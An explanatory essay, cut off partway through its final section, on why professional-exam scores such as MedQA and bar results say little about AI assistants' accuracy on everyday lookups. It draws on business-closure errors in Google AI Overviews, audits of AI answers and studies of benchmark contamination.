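# Why professional exam scores say little about an AI's reliability on everyday factual questions

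## Licensing exams and everyday lookups

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. In recent years, developers and researchers have given the models the exams that people must pass to practise law or medicine, and the models now do very well on most of them. People also ask the assistants everyday questions, such as when a shop closes, whether a bus still runs on Sundays, or what a museum charges. Inferring from exam scores that an assistant will answer these questions reliably depends on several separate claims, some much weaker than others.

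A licensing exam is a test people must pass to practise a profession. The two that appear most often in AI research are the US bar exam for lawyers and the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) for doctors. An everyday lookup is a question with a short answer that depends on the current state of the world, such as a shop's opening hours.

### What a licensing exam is for

Licensing exams exist to protect the public. In *Testing Basics*, Kane and Mroch (2017) of the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, explain that the exam identifies people who are not ready for entry-level practice by checking for a minimum of knowledge and skill. They describe the exams for doctors and accountants as serving the same purpose. They also caution that no exam can realistically cover everything a new lawyer needs, and that passing does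 not guarantee competence in every situation.

A licensing exam asks a hundred or more questions as a sample of a much larger body of knowledge, and examiners use the answers to draw a conclusion about the whole. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), a manual from the organisation that develops USMLE questions, says examiners should state what that larger body is. The USMLE covers what a doctor needs for general practice, before any specialty. The bar exam covers the work of a new lawyer, and the bar examiners commissioned a survey in 2011 and 2012 to find out what new lawyers do. Neither exam covers, or needs to cover, everyday facts such as a bakery's opening hours.

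### How examiners build the questions

Half of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, consists of written answers. The other half is a six-hour test of 200 multiple-choice questions, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martinez, 2024). Medical exam questions also follow a standard format, with a short description of a patient followed by a question and a list of options. In one of NBME's samples, a 32-year-old man has had four days of spreading weakness in his limbs, ten days after a respiratory infection, and has lost his reflexes. The marked answer for the most likely diagnosis is Guillain-Barré syndrome. Experts would agree that the other four options, though not absurd, are less likely.

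NBME wants question writers to include every relevant fact in the patient's story, so that a good candidate could answer without seeing the options. Bar essays follow the same principle. *Bar Battle of the Bots* (Losey, 2025) reprints instructions from one state's exam that tell candidates not to assume facts the question does not clearly state.

Candidates bring knowledge of rules to the exam, and those rules are mostly stable and widely published. Martinez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam tests very general law, not the doctrine of any particular state. NBME steers question writers towards common or potentially catastrophic problems and away from "zebras", medical slang for rare diagnoses. The rules do change. Losey's instructions call for the law in force on the day of the exam, and doctors revise their treatments. But these changes come slowly, and textbooks, courses and commentaries repeat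 them many times.

Examiners also agree on one correct answer to each question in advance, and they use statistics to find questions with flawed answer keys. If the strongest students split between two options, NBME treats the question as probably having two right answers and sends it back to an expert. The bar examiners try out new multiple-choice questions unscored before counting them toward a result. These checks remove most of the ambiguity from exam questions.

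The NBME rule most relevant here is that each question should test the application of knowledge, "not recall of an isolated fact". The manual adds that pure recall questions no longer fit its exams. That is a sensible policy for testing doctors, who should be able to reason about a patient as well as recite facts. But everyday lookups are mostly requests for isolated facts, and NBME has deliberately designed its exams to avoid questions like these.

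### How models came to sit the exams

Before 2023, exam results were middling. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of a full multiple-choice practice bar exam correctly, where blind guessing would get 25%. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, which reported this result, predicted that a language model would pass that part of the exam in the near future.

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and claimed that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Losey traces the claim to a study by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz and the legal software company Casetext. Martinez later disputed the percentile, but the claim had already spread.

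Medical scores rose in a similar way. The usual test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), the best score on it was 60.2% in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. The best model in that study's own tests, published in November 2026, reached 94.7%. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model by current standards, scored higher than GPT-4 had.

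Other testers found slightly higher top scores. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October and recorded 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, or 40 wrong answers (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026). MedQA scores no longer separate the leading models. By October, Vals AI had stopped testing new models for its public league table, *MedQA* (2026), because the top scores were so close together. Its final standings, from April, ranked o1, a model from 2024, first.

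Results on the American bar exam are similar. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) reports a test on 200 official practice questions in which ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.5% and 93.5%. Descrybe ran the test and was launching a rival product, which answered all 200 questions correctly.

Written papers and other countries' law give a less uniform result:

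- In Taiwan, *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found five models that met the bar exam's threshold on the legal subjects, with the Chinese essay left out.
- In Thailand, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) put eight models through three bar essay questions. Two reached the conventional pass mark of 15 out of 30, a lower share than among the 42 students who sat the same questions.
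- On Indian law exams, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on every multiple-choice paper. On written papers, with the drafting paper set aside, all five graders gave the human the higher total.

So "AI passes the bar" is true of some bar exams and some formats. But the argument about everyday questions shouldn't rely on the exceptions. The Thai and Indian results come from models that have since been superseded, and the argument should hold even for a model that gets nearly every exam question right. *From Small to Large* provides stronger evidence, showing that even within medicine, scores can rise on one benchmark and barely change on another. While MedQA scores climbed, the best score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research papers, went from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6% in 2026. The study concludes that only MedQA, the licensing-exam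 benchmark, has saturated.

### The bakery on Mill Street

Suppose someone asks an assistant: "Is the bakery on Mill Street open this Thursday?"

Suppose an examiner wanted to test whether a model can tell if a bakery is open this Thursday. The exam question would state that the bakery opens from seven to three, Monday to Saturday, that it closes on public holidays, and that this Thursday is a public holiday. Any current model would answer correctly, because the only difficulty in the original question was knowing those facts.

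To answer the question, the assistant first has to identify the right bakery, because many towns have a Mill Street and the shop may have a second branch or have recently changed its name. It needs today's date to know which Thursday "this Thursday" is. It also needs a current source for the hours, and the bakery's website, a map listing and an outdated directory may disagree. It has to check for exceptions, such as a holiday or a week when the baker is away, and the only notice may be a sheet of paper taped to the door. When the sources are old or contradictory, it has to be ready to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, and suggest ringing the bakery first.

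All of this is closer to a clerk's work than a doctor's, and none of it is hard in the way that diagnosing Guillain-Barré syndrome is.

| | Licensing-exam question | Everyday lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | In the question | Outside the question, perhaps not online at all |
| Knowledge needed | General rules that many textbooks repeat | One fact about one shop |
| How long the answer stays right | Usually years | Until the hours change |
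| What makes an answer right | A key that experts agreed on beforehand | Whether the door opens on Thursday |
| "Not sure" | Earns no marks | Sometimes the best reply |
| Who notices a mistake | The examiner, every time | Often nobody |

In the last row's example, if the assistant wrongly reports that the bakery is closed, the person stays home, the bakery loses a sale, and neither finds out about the mistake. Exam grading is designed to catch every error, but errors of this kind can pile up without anyone complaining.

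### Where an answer can come from

An assistant can get its facts from two places. One is its training data, the text from which the model learned. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its predictions fit that text better. Afterwards the model has only those numbers and can't look anything up in the text itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the result to VentureBeat as a kind of compressed memorising of huge swaths of the web, Wikipedia and books. A rule of contract law appears in the training data thousands of times, while the bakery may appear only twice, in a listing from before it changed hands. The data can't include a notice that the baker posted this morning.

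Exam scores for models are very often closed-book, meaning the model answers from its training alone. Freyer and colleagues, for example, sent each model the question and its four options and switched off browsing, tools and document search.

The other source is retrieval, which means fetching documents or database records for the model to answer from. Examples include a web search and a query to a map company's table of opening hours. Retrieval gives the model current material, but the model may still use the wrong document or misread the right one. An answer is grounded when it is based on a source that actually supports it. If an assistant answers "open until three" but links to a bakery of the same name in another town, the answer is not grounded, even though the assistant retrieved and cited a page.

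### From the score to the bakery

A deployer is an organisation that offers a model to users or builds it into a service, such as a map company or a city's tourist office. When a deployer treats a high exam score as a reason to let a model answer everyday questions, the reasoning is usually unstated, but it goes roughly like this.

1. The score shows that the model commands the exam's subject.
2. That ability carries over to other tasks, above all to easier ones.
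3. The facts those tasks need are in the model, or the system can fetch them.
4. High average accuracy makes a single answer dependable.

Therefore the deployer can put the system to work on everyday questions.

The conclusion depends on all four, and any one can fail even if the others hold. For example, a model might know medicine very well but have no way to find out what a baker decided this morning.

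Whether the score shows command of the subject depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. For models, the obvious worry is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. MedQA has been public for years. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure to its questions could have affected their results, but they did not measure that exposure.

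The argument from exam scores is probably persuasive mostly because people who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones. Anyone who can pass the bar can read a sign on a shop door, but examiners assume that ability rather than test it, along with everything else an adult candidate knows. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told VentureBeat that no biology exam asks whether animals are born, live for a while and die, because every student knows it, yet nobody could run a barnyard without knowing it. Someone has to check whether a model has such basic knowledge. Even for legal work, the exam's predictive validity, testing specialists' term for how well scores predict performance on the work that matters, is open to doubt. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: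 "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

A closed-book exam score is no evidence of how well a system can look up facts. The 96.86% on MedQA comes from a test in which every model had its search tools switched off. The score may reflect a great deal of medical knowledge and reasoning, but it cannot reflect skill at finding the right web page, noticing its date or preferring a bakery's own notice to an outdated directory.

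GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of 1,273 questions, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone which 40 it missed, or whether anything in the wording of those answers would have made them suspicious. This hardly matters on an exam, since a candidate can pass with many wrong answers and the examiners only want the total. But a person deciding whether to walk to Mill Street has only one answer to go on. The average would help if bakery questions resembled the exam questions and errors were spread evenly across them, but we can't assume either from an exam score.

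## How often assistants get everyday facts wrong

The bakery on Mill Street is invented, but real shops have had the same problem. During 2026, several owners learned from customers that Google's AI-written answers wrongly described their business as closed or about to close. Reports like these show that the mistake happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it occurs. Measuring that requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers, checking the answers, and counting both the right and wrong ones. Two tests published in 2026 did roughly this, one on businesses that an OpenAI model recommended and one on Google searches, though neither set out to test answers about opening hours.

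Much of the evidence concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above the ordinary links on many search pages. Google's Gemini model writes them using material from the search engine, so they are an example of retrieval rather than closed-book answering.

### Three businesses that had not closed

In July 2026, customers of Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant, in the Ontario village of Millbank, started asking whether it was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, had never discussed closing with anyone. On 18 July someone sent her a screenshot of a Google AI answer that gave the closing date as 31 July, according to CTV News' *Anna Mae’s Bakery and Restaurant not closing despite AI rumours*. An Illinois bakery with the same name had just announced that it was closing, and CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’ when Google’s AI Overview mistakenly said it* (2026) attributes the error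 to a mix-up between the two.

The system failed at the first step of the Mill Street question, identifying the right shop. The closing notice was genuine and recent, and the name on it matched, so a user who checked only those things would have found nothing wrong.

Google told CTV News that problems can arise when the web lacks high-quality information on a topic. Herrfort replies, in effect, that the restaurant's own website came up normally and didn't mention closing. Both may be right, since restaurants don't usually announce that they are staying open. But Google's explanation is incomplete, because the address alone would have been enough to tell a business in Ontario from one in Illinois.

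Herrfort typed a correction into Google's AI search bar and got back an apology and a promise to fix the error. The answer changed afterwards, and PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae’s Bakery to deny fake July 31* (2026) credits the exchange with solving the problem. That is doubtful, because the chatbot's promise doesn't show that anyone at Google acted on it, and a bookseller in Ohio had many such exchanges without lasting effect.

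The Viridian Bookshop opened in Willoughby, Ohio, in October 2025. In mid-July 2026, a customer told its co-owner, Chanel Bush, that an AI Overview had listed the shop as permanently closed. The customer had seen this a few weeks earlier while searching for local bookshops and had decided not to visit, according to Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed*. Bush ran the search and got the same result. The summary also gave the wrong address, 4041 Erie Street instead of 4081, Bush said in News 5 Cleveland's *We’re open local bookstore battles false Google AI summary*. Bush blames the error for a drop in sales that summer. The customer's story makes that plausible, though neither outlet gives sales figures.

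Bush had already claimed the shop's Google Business Profile, the listing that an owner can edit, but the AI summary appeared above it. PPC Land also reports that people who manage business listings have found wrong phone numbers in AI Overviews while Google's own business profiles listed the correct ones.

Bush argued with the chatbot for weeks. Its answers switched back and forth between correct and "permanently closed", and at one point the answer was that the shop had never existed. Each time Bush asked where the information came from, the reply cited a different source. These replies are poor evidence of the cause, and Bush told News 5 Cleveland that all the explanations so far were speculation. The results still varied in early September.

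When the station's own reporters searched for the shop, the AI summary correctly listed it as open. This inconsistency makes such errors harder to measure, because an auditor who asked only once would have recorded a correct answer in the newsroom but a mistake in Bush's shop.

The most recent case is also the least detailed. Curtis deCarion and his wife opened their first Esin Restaurant & Bar in 1998. In early November 2026, guests began asking why the branch in Danville, California, was closing, so they evidently believed that it was. It wasn't. Novinky.cz's *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám* (2026), a Czech news report, traces the claim to Gemini. According to its headline, the owner had to arrange the correction himself. Esin had been in business for 28 years, so a lack of information on the web doesn't explain the error, as it might for a bookshop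 less than a year old.

None of this evidence is enough to estimate an error rate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. If only one search in a million produced a false answer, there would still be more than 5 million false answers a year, so even a very low error rate could produce a few local news stories. A high error rate could also produce only a few, because errors of this kind often go unnoticed. All three stories came out only because customers happened to ask the staff.

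Surveys of users have a similar weakness. PPC Land cites research by NP Digital in which 25% of users had encountered errors in AI Overviews. Inaccurate answers made up 51% of the problems they reported, and outdated information another 21%. But the 25% is a share of users, so it doesn't measure how often answers are wrong, and people who search more often have more chances to see an error. The survey also misses errors that users believed.

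### An audit of recommended businesses

On 18 August 2026 the research firm Empirank published an audit of local recommendations by an OpenAI model with search switched on. Empirank has a commercial interest in the subject, so its results need more outside checking than they have had. They are still useful because the breakdown is detailed enough to show how much the error rate depends on what is counted.

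*1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Empirank started with 3,000 sampled businesses and kept those that an OpenAI model recommended in answer to local queries. Empirank then dropped nine recommendations because it couldn't safely identify the business, which left 182 businesses and 1,257 factual claims about them. It sorted the claims by whether the available evidence supported them, and used AI agents instead of human reviewers for quality control.

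The evidence confirmed 749 claims and contradicted 24. Another five were too ambiguous to judge. For the remaining 479, more than a third of the total, Empirank found nothing that either confirmed or contradicted them. Depending on how one treats that last group, the same audit gives very different error rates:

| What one counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims among all claims | 24 of 1,257 | 1.9% |
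| Wrong claims among those the evidence settled | 24 of 773 | 3.1% |
| Businesses with at least one wrong claim | 20 of 182 | 11.0% |
| Wrong claims, if every unconfirmed claim were false | 503 of 1,257 | 40.0% |

The error rate is 1.9% only if all 479 unconfirmed claims are true, and 40% only if they are all false, and neither is likely. If one in ten of them were false, about 72 claims in the audit would be wrong and the rate would be 5.7%, three times the lowest figure.

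The 3.1% figure assumes that unconfirmed claims are wrong about as often as the rest. They could be wrong more often, because the model may have made some up, or less often, because some may be true but undocumented. Empirank could confirm only 5 of 26 claims about accreditation, for example, and attributes this mostly to missing evidence. A plumber's trade licence may appear only in a membership registry, or nowhere public. Empirank rightly reports the unconfirmed claims separately from the wrong ones, so 1.9% is a minimum for the error rate rather than an estimate of it.

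The 11% is closer to what a customer experiences. The model made about seven testable claims for each business it recommended, so a small error rate per claim produces a larger error rate per business. Five of the 182 businesses had at least one error that Empirank classed as high severity.

The audit also found that the model was right on 96.9% of the claims that the evidence could confirm or refute. Empirank confirmed 181 of 182 claims about a business's identity, so a person who asks such a system to recommend a local firm will almost always get a real one.

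Two features of the sample make these figures look better than they should, though. Empirank dropped the nine recommendations it couldn't identify, which may have been the cases most like the mix-up in Millbank. It also checked only businesses that the model recommended. A system that listed the Viridian Bookshop as permanently closed would be unlikely to recommend it, so the shop would not have been in the audit. The method can find wrong details about a business the model recommends, but it will miss most businesses that the model wrongly leaves out.

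Links to sources were a weak guide to accuracy. Empirank confirmed 59.9% of claims in recommendations that came with a citation and 53.4% of claims in those without. The second group covers only 12 businesses, and a recommendation counted as cited even if the link supported just one sentence in it. The gap between types of source was larger. Empirank confirmed 75.2% of the claims that rested only on a business's own material, against 57.5% of those that rested only on other people's. A business's own website may well be the more accurate source, but claims taken from it are also easier to confirm because they can be checked against the same website.

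### AI Overviews on a set of factual questions

Oumi, a company that offers tools for building AI models, ran a larger test of Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. Hardly anyone had previously studied how often these summaries contain mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains how the test worked and also promotes Oumi's products.

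Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. Its software entered each question into Google as a person would, took a screenshot of the AI overview, and collected the passages the overview cited. One AI model compared the overview with the reference answer to check whether it was correct. A second model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview.

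Oumi measured the accuracy of Google's AI overviews in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91% across 4,326 searches.

Readers could easily have believed some of the remaining errors. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the *Times* had 1986. Another linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website but wrongly stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

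Even so, 91% is a good result on questions like these, and much of it is due to search. The Miami Herald reports that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own test, and that Google considers AI Overviews more accurate than Gemini alone. The tests differ, so the gap between that 28% and the 9% error rate for AI Overviews is only a rough guide to how much search helps. But the gap is large, so a model's score without search can understate the finished product's accuracy.

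Google disputed the study, and its spokesperson Ned Adriance told the *Times* that it had "serious holes". The company objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. It prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions, with fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. This mostly answers the objection about wrong reference answers, but not the one about unrealistic questions, because Google's version draws on the same questions.

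Google is right on that point, at least for judging everyday lookups. Far more people want to know whether a museum is open today than what year it opened. The opening year is harder to get right because fewer pages mention it than mention the hours, but easier because it doesn't change. The SimpleQA result alone doesn't show whether the error rate for opening hours is above or below 9%.

Search Engine Land multiplied the test's error rate by Google's total traffic and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This estimate is undermined by two assumptions: that every search produces an overview, which Oumi found to be false, and that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

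Oumi analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages that its software could locate, which left 1,609 from the Gemini 3 round. With a sample that large, chance alone would move the 91% by only a point or two. The bigger concern is that the overviews Oumi had to leave out may have been better or worse than the rest.

AI models did the grading, and they may have made mistakes. Webb reports that people checked a small sample of the judgements by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. Webb gives no such figure for the model that judged correctness, and calls it GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. But that model was given the reference answer, which made its job fairly simple, so grading errors seem unlikely to account for much of the 9%.

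The results on grounding are much less favourable to Google. Only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. This is a strict standard, because the average overview made three claims and a single unsupported one was enough to fail it. Oumi measured whether a reader could confirm each claim from the cited passage, and found that a third of all claims were unsupported. Webb calls these claims hallucinated, but the test doesn't establish that, because Oumi couldn't see what material Gemini had received. The model may have drawn on another part of the cited page, or on a source that Google didn't show.

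An overview can get the main answer wrong even when its sources support some of its claims. In overviews that got the question wrong, the cited passages supported about half of the claims, compared with about two thirds in correct ones. A reader who follows a link and confirms part of an overview therefore learns little about the rest.

### Whether newer systems do better

The rise from 85% to 91% suggests that the move to Gemini 3 helped. But part of the difference could come from the questions, because Oumi couldn't assess overviews for the same set of questions in both rounds. On the 158 questions that produced an overview it could assess both times, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, or from about 17 wrong answers to about nine.

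A change of eight answers could be luck. Gemini 2 also scored 89% on these 158 questions but 85% in the wider test, so the choice of questions changed the score almost as much as the new model did. Both comparisons show an improvement, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Over the same 158 questions, the share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, or from about 82 overviews to 60. That drop is harder to attribute to chance. The share that were correct but made at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Search Engine Land gives the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers only, but Webb's breakdown shows that they are shares of all 158. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

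After the upgrade, Google's users were more likely to get a right answer but less likely to be able to confirm it from the cited passages. That trade may be acceptable for a historical date, but it is worse for someone about to drive to a restaurant in Millbank, who needs to see whether the closing notice comes from Ontario or Illinois.

The false closures in Millbank, Willoughby and Danville were all discovered after Oumi's February test, so the move to Gemini 3 did not end such errors. They may have become rarer since 2025, but neither audit can show whether they have, because Oumi compared two versions of Google's system on general knowledge and Empirank examined a single OpenAI configuration once.

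## Leaked questions, answer formats and reported scores

None of these mistakes is evidence against the exam scores themselves. But the argument from exam score to bakery assumes that the score shows command of the exam's own subject, and there are two reasons to doubt even that. The model may have seen the questions before, and the answer options may help it pick answers it couldn't have produced alone. Both effects are real, but for the strongest models neither seems large enough to account for a pass.

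### Leaks, paraphrases and ordinary study

The simplest kind of contamination is a verbatim leak, a word-for-word copy of a test question in the training data, perhaps with its answer. A paraphrase leak is harder to spot. For example, NBME's sample patient is a man with spreading weakness after a respiratory infection. If the training data describes a woman whose legs weaken two weeks after food poisoning, and gives the diagnosis, a model that learns her case has more or less learned the answer to his. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such a text a semantic duplicate, which they define as one where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question.

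A neurology textbook also links this kind of weakness to Guillain-Barré syndrome, and reading it is not cheating. Human candidates practise on sample questions too, so it is hard to separate studying from learning leaked questions. One way is to check how widely the benefit extends. Studying neurology should help with any question about nerves, whereas training on near copies of a test may help with that test, including questions that never leaked, but with little else. Spiesberger and colleagues call the narrower pattern shallow generalisation.

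### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for leaks by comparing text. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that a test question shared with the training data, and for GPT-4 it searched for matching strings of 50 characters. A paraphrased question shares few such passages with the original. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these filters and several others on semantic duplicates they had already confirmed. On problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the combined filters removed 0.6%.

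They could run this check because the developers of one model, Olmo 3, publish its training data. In a 1% sample of the text from its main training phase, plus everything from the later phases, they found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the Codeforces problems. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, also appeared verbatim in one of Olmo's training sets, an error its developers have since fixed. Outsiders can't search most other models' training data, and Roig cites an October 2024 count in which only nine of 30 prominent models came with any report of overlap between training and test data.

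To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues gave models extra training on duplicates of half a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, Olmo gained about 20 points on each half. When duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, models still gained 10 to 11 points on the half without duplicates.

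That is a large effect from a small leak, but it only shows what contamination could do, because the team had to generate the MuSR duplicates after finding no natural ones in the Olmo data they searched. The evidence that the benefit stays narrow is also weak for MuSR. Olmo did no better afterwards on a related detective-story test, but it had scored barely above chance there to begin with. None of these benchmarks is a licensing exam. MedQA may well be more exposed than MuSR, since exam-preparation sites are full of patient stories in the same style, but these experiments can't show how much its scores have risen as a result.

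### Writing a new test

Someone who can't inspect the training data can write fresh questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In the best-known attempt, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that most developers were then using. People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model, and the team kept them private.

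Such a comparison is misleading if the new test is harder, so the team put most of its effort into matching the new test to the original. Annotators wrote problems with a set number of steps, in the same proportions as the original. Asked to pick the odd one out from four old problems and one new one, people chose the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

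The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and several families of models, including Mistral and Phi, showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed almost none. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorising was part of the cause. But even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic, though less than its public score suggested.

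A parallel test can also miss the effect of training on near copies of the original questions. If that training helps with unseen questions in the same style, it will raise scores on both tests, and no gap will appear. A small gap is therefore good evidence against rote recall of particular questions, but weaker evidence against heavy drilling in a question type.

Comparing a model's results on older and newer questions is an easier way to detect leaks. In an example that Roig relays, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy Codeforces problems and found that it regularly solved those added before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones. Problems don't become that much harder overnight, so GPT-4 had probably memorised the earlier ones.

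For medical exams, the most direct recent evidence comes from *From Small to Large*, in which Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, although distinctive options can reveal a question to a model that has never seen it. The more useful result is that accuracy held up on the questions a model could not reconstruct. It should have fallen there if the model's score had depended on memory. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was new to the model, and leaked paraphrases could have raised accuracy on both groups of questions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models pass medical exams mainly by remembering the questions.

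### Leaks that happen during the test

A model with web search can also find the answer key while it is taking the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the searches of Tongyi Deep Research, a system that reads web pages in several rounds before answering. For nearly a quarter of the questions they used from MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, the system found a page with both the question and the answer. It answered more than 95% of those questions correctly, compared with 87% overall.

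On MedQA, the same system found leaked answers to only 34 of 1,273 questions, but Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions that the team sampled. Exposure evidently depends heavily on how a system searches. The effect on overall scores was at most 4%, partly because these systems answer many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Public exams are still a poor test of retrieval, because a system can appear good at research by finding the answer key, and everyday questions, such as what this Thursday's opening hours are, don't have one.

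### Taking away the right answer

Researchers can also alter the old questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the right answer, which left 68 questions. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, while one that had learned to associate symptoms with certain words would probably choose something else.

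All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The first two lost the least of the six. Both are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The altered questions are also harder, which could also explain some of the drop. On a normal exam, a candidate only has to find the best option. When that option is removed, the candidate has to reject the runner-up, which examiners chose because it is plausible. The study has no human scores on the altered questions, so we can't tell how much a good doctor's score would drop. The size of each drop is also uncertain because there were only 68 questions.

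Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, ran a broader set of alterations on eight models. Their August preprint covers four medical benchmarks, and the version in *npj Digital Medicine* that December covers five. They started from questions that the models had answered correctly and counted how often the answers survived a change. Each change tested an assumption that examiners can normally make about people:

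- A right answer reflects applied knowledge, not a memorised reply. The team shuffled the options, then padded the list to 26. The larger models mostly coped, while the small ones lost many of their correct answers.
- The same question in a different form gets the same answer. The team turned each question into a true-or-false judgement. Most large models stayed consistent in recognising true statements while they could see the other options, but OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ slipped badly when the options disappeared.
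- A candidate notices when no option is right. Every model did poorly here, even with "None of the above" on the list. When only the instructions mentioned that possibility, most models got fewer than 40% of the questions right.

Wen and colleagues conclude that all three assumptions fail. That is too strong for the first, since their own large models mostly kept their scores after the shuffling. Because the models had already answered every selected question correctly, chance variation could only lower the results, although a majority vote over five attempts would have limited this. But questions that several models get right tend to be easy, so harder ones might have produced bigger drops.

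The failure to notice a missing answer is the most worrying result for everyday lookups. A model faces much the same problem when a user asks about a bakery on Mill Street and the search returns three bakeries, all on other streets. The eight models are now old, and the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama in the smaller study suggests that newer reasoning models may do better.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on that point. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on altered questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They replaced some correct options with "None of the answers is correct". In other questions they removed combined options such as "C and D are correct" and asked for every correct answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 points lower on the English versions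 and 31 points lower on the Polish. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, because a model now had to name the exact set of correct answers. Five statements allow 31 possible sets, whereas the original question had five options. The team didn't test the leading commercial models.

One model in this study, the small medical model MediPhi, improved on the altered Polish questions because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct" whenever they offered it. A model can therefore pass this kind of check, like the original exam, for a bad reason.

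Lasik and colleagues also checked for contamination by estimating how much of each exam a model had seen. The 2026 exams did not show much less exposure than those from 2015, as they should have if leaks explained the scores. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimates were about 9% for 2015, 6% for 2020 and 10% for 2026. Since that model came out in February 2026, some of the 10% is probably noise. The large drops in this study therefore seem to have more to do with question format than with leaks.

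### What the options contribute

With four options, blind guessing earns 25%. A candidate who knows 76% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 82%. Near the top of the scale this matters less, and a score of 94.7% corresponds to knowing about 93%. (Guessing also costs nothing on these exams, which affects how developers train models.)

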